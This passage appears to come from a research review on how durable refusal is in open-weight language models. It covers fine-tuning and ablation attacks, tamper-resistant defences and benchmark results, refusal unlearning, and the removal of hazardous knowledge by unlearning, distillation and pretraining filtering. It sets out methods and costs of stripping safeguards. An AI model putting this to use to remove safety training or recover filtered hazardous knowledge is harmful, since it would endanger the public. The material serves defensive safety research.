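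L(θ) − L(θ − α g/|g|) ≈ α|g|

Minimising it flattens the harmful loss around the current weights. In the illustration above, this would be like one pathway losing 0.02 per step instead of 0.1, and so lasting 200 steps instead of 40. The attacker can respond with a higher learning rate, and the harmful loss may not stay flat once the weights have moved some distance.

Tamper-resistant safeguards, or TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, look further ahead. During safety training, TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy behaves safely. In outline:

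loss = safety loss after a simulated attack + λ × loss on harmless data before it

TAR exposes the model to fine-tuning attacks during training, much as fail-closed training exposes it to ablation. It therefore has a similar problem, because a real attack may run longer or use different data and settings than the attacks used in training.

Both methods change the model before release, so they can in principle protect a model that anyone can download. Other defences work only while the developer controls the fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) combines a refusal loss during safety training with a weighted form of fine-tuning. Adding only the refusal loss to Booster made models less harmful after fine-tuning on 1,000 or 1,500 examples, but the researchers intend the two parts to be used together. *RefusalGuard* also modifies the fine-tuning procedure. Its main safety test used only ten harmful examples.

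### Results under stronger attacks

How durable a defence appears depends heavily on who attacks it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of defences whose developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* also cites *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that unreliable tests had already led to conclusions that later work contested or overturned.

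One reason is that a developer may try only a few attack settings, while an attacker can try many and keep the best. If a random choice of settings has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a defence, a single test will usually make the defence look sound, but the chance that at least one of 40 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. A search that learns from earlier tries should do better.

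Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark around this kind of search. They tested 21 open models with nine attacks: six forms of harmful fine-tuning, two of harmless fine-tuning, and one that optimised input vectors without changing the weights. Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples and ran for up to 1,024 steps. For every model and fine-tuning attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

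The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B under full fine-tuning fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro. A drop that large would make the model much less useful to an attacker.

The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Training on harmful examples with added jailbreak wording was usually the most damaging. All the fine-tuning attacks used AdamW, a version of Adam. In a separate search that also allowed plain gradient descent, the best attacks still used AdamW.

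Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence already built in: ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers, CRL and TAR. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal activations behind harmful answers. CRL pushes the activations for harmful prompts close together so that the model cannot answer them in detail. The table shows each model's average refusal over the malicious attacks and its general ability before any attack.

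| Version | Harmful requests refused after attack (%) | MMLU-Pro before attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | About 45 |
| ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers and CRL | About 9 to 13 | At least 40 |
| TAR | 38 | 18 |

TAR is the only one of the five that clearly made refusal more durable, but it greatly lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score. Part of the low score came from answers in the wrong format, but a judge that allowed for this raised it only to 24 per cent. Guessing among the test's ten choices would give about 10 per cent. TAR's worst harm score was still 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

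The benefit was smaller when Hossain and colleagues trained models with TAR themselves, using its default settings. The average harm score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 in the Llama 3 8B chat model and did not improve in the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and one other defence each left the score within 0.04 of the undefended model's in both chat models. RSN-Tune is a version of SN-Tune that strengthens only the safety neurons that general tasks do not use. Concentrating refusal in dedicated neurons therefore did not protect it either, although the researchers could not confirm that RSN-Tune worked as intended, even with its original code.

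Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2 per cent harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama 3 8B. Tuning TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 in the Llama chat model. Full-strength LoRA fine-tuning brought the score to at least 0.82 in all three cases. These results are consistent with the defences slowing the loss of refusal without preventing it.

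In a preliminary test, larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than smaller ones. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B had a harm score of 0.93 and the 8B version had 0.83. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.81. Larger models may have more room for separate refusal directions, but if ordinary training gave the 70B and 32B models extra directions, those directions did not protect them. The comparison is imperfect because larger models write better answers, which raises the harm score.

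### What the ReFAT result adds

ReFAT provides the closest existing evidence on redundancy, because it trains a model to refuse without its current refusal direction. This made refusal in Llama 3 8B much harder to ablate, but in this case the resistance did not carry over to fine-tuning. After the benchmark's malicious fine-tuning attacks, the ReFAT model refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

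Conversely, defences against fine-tuning seem not to stop ablation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites tests of such defences on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the attacker tried up to 96 versions of a single-layer ablation and kept the best. The attack still succeeded on 79 to 98 per cent of requests, compared with 99 per cent without a defence. A defence that works against one of these attacks therefore still needs to be tested against the other.

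However, ReFAT is only weak evidence about models with several pathways, because it may have moved refusal without creating a backup. The benchmark also reports how harmful a model became under the strongest attack, but not how long that took. Its results might therefore not show a delay like the one in the earlier illustration, where one model fails after 40 steps and another after 200, because both have failed by step 1,024.

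### A fair comparison

A proper test needs models that differ in the number of refusal pathways and in as little else as possible. Researchers could start from one model and train four groups on the same harmful requests, refusals and harmless examples, for the same number of updates:

- The fail-closed group trains with all previously found refusal directions removed.
- The newest-only group trains with only the latest direction removed.
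- The random group trains with the same number of random directions removed.
- The ordinary group trains with nothing removed.

The newest-only group is the most useful control. The variant that Coalson and Hong trained this way also had several directions that could cause refusal, but unlike the fail-closed model, it complied once all ten were removed. If the newest-only group resisted fine-tuning as well as the fail-closed group, training under ablation might be helping for some reason other than redundancy. The random group tests whether any training under damage has the same effect.

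Before the fine-tuning attack, researchers would have to confirm that the fail-closed models have several pathways, each able to sustain refusal when all the others are disabled. If no model meets this condition, researchers could not learn anything about redundancy from a loss of refusal after fine-tuning.

The groups also need to refuse equally strongly at the start, and matching their measured refusal rates doesn't ensure this. One model might refuse a typical harmful request with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.9999. On a test of 200 requests, the first would answer about two and the second probably none, so their refusal rates would be almost the same. But their log-odds of refusing, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 4.6 and 9.2. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 0.1 per step, the first model reaches a probability of one half after 46 steps and the second after 92. Researchers could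 therefore mistake a single, stronger pathway for several pathways. They should match the groups on log-odds as well as on over-refusal and general ability, perhaps by choosing among checkpoints saved during safety training.

### Varying the attack

The fine-tuning data should include harmful answers, harmful answers with jailbreak wording, general harmless instructions and a narrow harmless task. Researchers should test each kind at a wide range of learning rates. They should repeat the search for effective settings in every group, because the settings that break an ordinary model fastest may not be the fastest for a fail-closed model.

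The attacks should include both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It may seem that LoRA would spare some pathways because it makes a more limited change, but there is no guarantee of this. Coalson and Hong also trained fail-closed models with LoRA at rank 128, and these performed about as well as the fully trained ones. If that training adds BA to a weight matrix W, an attacker's update of −BA has the same rank and removes it exactly:

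(W + BA) − BA = W

A rank-128 update can therefore undo the whole defence, although harmful fine-tuning may not find that update. Updates of much lower rank can remove refusal from other models. The LoRA attacks in the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues used ranks between 8 and 64.

Running some attacks with plain gradient descent and others with Adam would also help test whether inactive backups survive because their gradients are small. If they do, the fail-closed group should have a larger advantage under plain gradient descent. If the advantage is the same with both optimizers, the backups probably survive for another reason.

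Repeating the attack many times on one model cannot replace training several models, since all those runs test a single outcome of safety training. The number of models needed depends on how much they vary. Suppose the natural logarithm of the number of steps to failure has a standard deviation of 0.5 between models in a group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

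n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / (ln 2)² ≈ 8.2

or nine models. The spread of 0.5 is a guess, and a small pilot study could replace it. Training that many models should be affordable. Xie and colleagues report under 15 minutes of training for DSA, and Coalson and Hong spent about 6 per cent of their project's 5,200 GPU hours on training, or roughly 310 hours for all their models. Most of the cost would come from searching for good attacks.

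### Measuring how refusal fails

The main outcome would be the number of fine-tuning steps until a model gives useful answers to half of a set of new harmful requests while keeping at least 90 per cent of its original general ability. Some models fail after only a few updates, so researchers should test after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and more often around the point of failure. If a model still refuses at the last step, researchers should count it as lasting longer than the limit, because dropping such runs would remove the most durable models from the comparison.

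Step counts are comparable only between runs with the same learning rate and batch size, so the groups should be compared separately at each combination of the two. The fastest successful attack on each group should also be reported separately, because a real attacker would look for it. A defence that doubles the typical number of steps but leaves the fastest attack unchanged offers little protection against such an attacker.

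Researchers also need to measure the pathways at each checkpoint, using a copy of the model so that the measurements don't affect training. They can search for a new refusal direction after each removal, as in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, which plots attack success against the number of directions removed. A second attack uses gradients to find a set of directions to remove together, and can catch cases that the step-by-step search misses.

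These curves could show damage that refusal rates miss. A model might refuse 98 per cent of harmful requests both before fine-tuning and after 20 steps. If it takes five removals to end refusal before fine-tuning but only one after those 20 steps, the model has lost its backup pathways.

At the same checkpoints, researchers should record how well the model recognises harm, measured at the end of the request, how strong the refusal signal is just before the answer, and how strongly the model favours compliance. Once refusal has failed, they can restore the original activations of one pathway at a time, then of all the pathways together. If restoring any one pathway brings refusal back, the pathways had weakened but their shared output still worked. If restoring all of them doesn't, either the shared output no longer works or a compliance signal is overriding the pathways.

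Coalson and Hong did not test models trained for extended reasoning, and they warn that refusal in such models may depend on nonlinear mechanisms that their method would miss. A first test could use the older models, where the fail-closed method is known to work, but the result would need to be repeated on a current model.

### Results for and against redundancy

| Result for the fail-closed group | Interpretation |
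|---|---|
| It lasts longer than every control, and its pathways fail one after another | Strong support for redundancy |
| It lasts longer, but the newest-only or random group does equally well | Training under damage helps, with or without redundancy |
| It lasts longer only with some data or learning rates | Redundancy may slow some attacks, but an attacker can choose others |
| It lasts no longer, and its pathways weaken together | Fine-tuning acts as a common cause of failure |
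| It lasts no longer, although its pathways remain strong | Compliance overrides refusal, or the shared output has failed |
| It fails sooner than the ordinary group | Refusal may depend on many weak pathways added together |

A researcher who measured only the pathways could easily misread the fifth result. Redundancy would have survived in a narrow sense, but the model would still answer harmful requests.

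Even if the tests strongly support redundancy, the extra pathways might give an open model little practical protection. In 2023, five fine-tuning updates made Llama-2 7B give answers with the highest harmfulness rating to half of a set of harmful requests. A model that lasted five times as long would take 25 updates, which would still require very little effort from an attacker. If the developer had also released a version without the extra pathways, the attacker could use that one instead.

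A modest delay could help more against accidental damage than against deliberate attacks, because a company adapting a model to its own work is not searching for settings that remove refusal. CRL, one of the defences in the benchmark, helped Llama 3 8B only against accidental damage. It lowered the model's average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the score after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

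## Unlearning applied to refusal and to hazardous knowledge

Redundancy should help a developer when an attacker uses unlearning to remove refusal. But it hinders the developer's own attempts to unlearn hazardous knowledge, because knowledge stored in several places in a model is harder to remove.

The same loss, called gradient difference, can serve both purposes:

loss = −(loss on text to remove) + α × (loss on text to keep)

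Here α sets the balance between forgetting and preserving other answers.

### Unlearning refusal

Because this loss penalises refusals without rewarding compliance, a model that refuses strongly should resist unlearning better at first than one that refuses weakly, at least under plain gradient descent. In the earlier example, each refusal pathway added 3 to a refusal score R, and the compliance score was 2. Unlearning pushes R down with a gradient of 1 − P(refuse), which is 0.27 with one pathway and 0.0009 with three. Under harmful fine-tuning, the starting gradient instead rose from 0.73 with one pathway to 0.999 with three. Adam would cancel much of the advantage against unlearning by scaling up small gradients.

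Later in training, the comparison reverses. The gradient of harmful fine-tuning shrinks once the model complies, which can leave weakened pathways in place. The unlearning gradient rises towards 1 as refusals become rare, so it continues to weaken any pathway that still affects the output.

Nobody appears to have tested unlearning refusal on a model trained to have several refusal pathways. The closest experiment is in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls its method refusal unlearning, but the method uses the ordinary supervised loss on altered harmless examples, with no term to preserve other answers. The table gives the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI's harmful requests that a judge rated safe.

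| Model | Original | After plain harmless fine-tuning | After refusal unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99.4 | 92.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 90.3 | 67.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100.0 | 77.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5 | 67.9 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 61.8 | 41.5 |

Plain fine-tuning on the same source data did much less damage in most of these models. Training on examples altered in a way unrelated to refusal also had less effect, especially in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-OSS 20B, which had resisted ablation of a single direction, fell from 99.1 to 45.8 per cent. It also lost much of its ability to write database queries, while the Gemma 2 models kept most of theirs.

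Customers of a fine-tuning service can also produce this effect. The share of safe answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97.0 to 52.1 per cent after fine-tuning on a larger set of altered harmless examples.

Many of the resulting answers still opened with a refusal phrase and then complied, so a search for stock phrases would have counted them as refusals. Guo and colleagues argue that training on harmless prompts removes a refusal more easily the more it depends on its own opening words and the less it depends on the request. If so, extra pathways that act only at the opening would help little, but a pathway that checks for harm again later in the answer might survive.

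### How suppressed knowledge comes back

Unlearning can suppress hazardous knowledge by weakening the stored facts or by reducing access to them, and both can produce the same answers. Suppose the score for the right answer to question i is s × kᵢ, where kᵢ is how strongly the model stores the fact and s controls access to all such facts. Before unlearning, s = 1 and every kᵢ = 10.

Suppose a model's score on fact i is s × kᵢ, where kᵢ is how strongly the fact is stored and s is how easily the model can access all the facts. Initially, s is 1 and each kᵢ is 10. Suppression lowers s to 0.01, while removal lowers every kᵢ to 0.1. Both reduce each score from 10 to 0.1, so ordinary questions can't distinguish the two models, but retraining on some of the facts can. In the suppressed model, retraining raises s, which also restores the facts left out of the retraining. In the model whose facts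 were removed, retraining raises kᵢ only for the facts it covers. Redundant storage has a similar effect to suppression. If the model stores each fact in two places and unlearning clears only one, retraining may restore access to the other.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this difference into a test. They define removal by mutual information. If U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning and Y is the true answer to a question, the information is gone when

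MI(U(θ); Y) = 0

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If this fact were perfectly removed from a model, the resulting weights would not be predictably different from those if the founding year had been 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by trying to recover unlearned facts. They used sets of facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided each set into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five groups in Llama 3 8B, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. For unlearning, they tried gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction.

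For knowledge from pretraining, retraining restored accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88 per cent of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for dates, general exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Retraining still recovered most of the unlearned dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on unrelated questions to 25 per cent.

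The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. Unlearning may therefore look more thorough in experiments that teach a model facts and then remove them than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

In a harder test, Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by updating only the second half, so the knowledge was certain to remain. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent after unlearning and rose to 83 per cent after retraining on other birthdays.

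However, the test can miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because restoring access to one fact would then not restore access to the others. Low recovery is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than high recovery is that it was only suppressed.

### A procedure for telling removal from suppression

A developer can check an unlearning method as follows:

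1. Collect related facts that nobody could work out from one another, and split them at random into a retraining set and a held-out set.
2. Unlearn both sets, using different wording from the test questions.
3. Retrain the model on the retraining set only, at a range of learning rates, and keep the best accuracy on the held-out set.
4. Retrain the original model in the same way, along with a comparable model that never had the knowledge.

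The last model is important because retraining can teach the format of the questions or useful habits of guessing. With its accuracy as a baseline, the share of knowledge recovered is

share recovered = (unlearned − never knew) / (original − never knew)

where each term is held-out accuracy after retraining. Deeb and Roger instead divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's, which makes recovery look higher. Suppose guessing gives 25 per cent and the original model scores 80. An unlearned model that can only guess would score 25/80, or 31 per cent, on their measure and zero on this one. The birthday results below 35 per cent may therefore mean that almost nothing came back. As a check, the researchers retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy.

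The same design could show whether fine-tuning has erased refusal or only suppressed it. Researchers would retrain the fine-tuned model to refuse some kinds of harmful request, test whether it also refuses other kinds, and compare it with a model that had never learned to refuse.

Some newer unlearning methods slow relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a standard method's effectiveness on hazardous biology fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after three passes of relearning, but stayed at 0.74 with an added step that makes the model harder to retrain. The attack retrained the model on examples of the unlearned material, so the result measures how slowly the model relearns, not how much knowledge was left in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used the held-out test and compared methods that had equal accuracy before retraining.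 Its method allowed less recovery, so the gain did not come simply from stronger initial unlearning.

### Distillation into new weights

A model that behaves perfectly after unlearning may still retain the unwanted capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

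Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, so it may not transfer abilities that the original model has but no longer shows. Lee and colleagues used this to strengthen ordinary unlearning. They first suppressed an ability, then distilled the model into a new one that started with random weights. The new model relearned the ability much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the data.

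Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. More damage made relearning slower but took more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. It held up after 40 and 500 relearning steps, while most other methods deteriorated.

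The advantage was less clear in a realistic test on Gemma 2 2B. The method slowed relearning of WMDP knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too briefly, since the repair used only 0.015 per cent as much text as pretraining.

Distillation could also remove backup refusal pathways. A dormant backup has little effect on a model's outputs, so training a student only on those outputs would not push it to develop one. If a developer trains a large model to have several refusal pathways and then distils it into a smaller one, the student may refuse as often as the original but have only one pathway. No one seems to have tested this. The developer could check for the loss by repeating the ablation tests on the student, or avoid it by adding the extra pathways after distillation.

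### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

A model that never learns hazardous knowledge has no redundant copies of it to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

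The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training resisted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts harmful activations, but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models could still take under $100 of computing. They also filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even in the largest model. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data may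 be the real obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Filtering is probably more useful for information that is scarce than for information anyone can download.

Data filters also make mistakes, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only those parts, and the model is trained on other text with them switched off. Deleting the reserved parts after training removes the knowledge. Unlabelled text on the subject also tends to update them, so the method tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. The method is the opposite of training for redundancy, because it concentrates the knowledge in one place and trains the rest of the model to work without it.

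In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, the resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU. Simple filtering did almost as well, at 85 million tokens with a narrow filter and 92 million with a broad one. The method's main advantage over filtering was a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge, though it used about 6 per cent more compute.

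*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made some of the removed text less probable. The table shows how many medical tokens, in millions, each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text.

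| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining made relearning take about 20 times as much training in the largest model, while adding RMU afterwards made it take only 1.5 times as much. Timing seems to matter, perhaps because the rest of the model develops around the suppression. But the attack eventually undid every defence, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data.

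The experiments also include a clear case of suppression that looked like removal. In the smallest model, a change to how the optimiser kept its running averages raised the loss on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 without the change. Yet the two versions took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to undo, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone did.

Token counts from different studies are hard to compare. The effect of filtering lasted for about 0.1 million tokens here and for 85 million or more in the Wikipedia experiment, but the models, subjects and definitions of recovery all differed. The ratios within each study are more informative.

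### Missing knowledge and refusal as degenerate defences

Missing knowledge can be a second defence alongside refusal if the aim is to prevent the model from giving useful help with a hazardous request. Refusal and missing knowledge then do the same job in some cases and different jobs in others, as degenerate parts do in biology. Missing knowledge is not a second refusal pathway, however, because it does not make the model refuse.

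| Disturbance | Trained refusal | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the refusal direction | Usually fails | Should hold, since ablation adds no facts |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text | Often weakens | Held in *Deep Ignorance* |
| Hazardous text supplied with the request | Can hold | Fails |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous material | Fails quickly if the examples reward compliance | Lasts longer, then fails |
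| Harmful request that needs no special knowledge | Can hold | Gives no protection |

O'Brien and colleagues explain the last row by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can keep them out. A tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests does not depend on such facts, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably prevented it.

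Fine-tuning a model on compliant answers full of hazardous detail undermines both defences in the same run, weakening refusal and supplying the missing knowledge. An attacker can also defeat them one at a time, in which case the costs add rather than multiply. If ablating refusal costs $5 and relearning the knowledge costs $100, defeating both costs about $105. Refusal adds little to that total, although it still stops people who never modify the model.

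O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering together with circuit breakers, which differ from refusal but also act on a trained model. Filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained the relevant passage, and circuit breakers largely prevented this. The combination also resisted some prompt and activation attacks better than filtering alone. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then questioned with the passage in the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also recommends combining filtering with other defences, because a filtered model can still use information from a search tool.

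The most direct evidence on refusal comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the pretraining data of 1.8-billion-parameter models, then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. When the filter had removed individual medical tokens, the model refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. This suggests that a model may not need to know a subject well to recognise questions about it. When the filter had removed whole documents, however, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Combining data filtering with refusal training can therefore work or cause severe over-refusal, depending on the type of filter.

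Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. It could tell medicine from other subjects, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. If they are right, filtering and refusal training are less independent than they look, because fine-tuning on medical text would make the subject familiar, which could weaken refusal as well as teach the model what filtering had removed. They did not test this by fine-tuning the refusing models on medical text. Such a test would need four versions of a model (with and without filtering, each with and without refusal training) and would measure both refusal and knowledge as fine-tuning continued.
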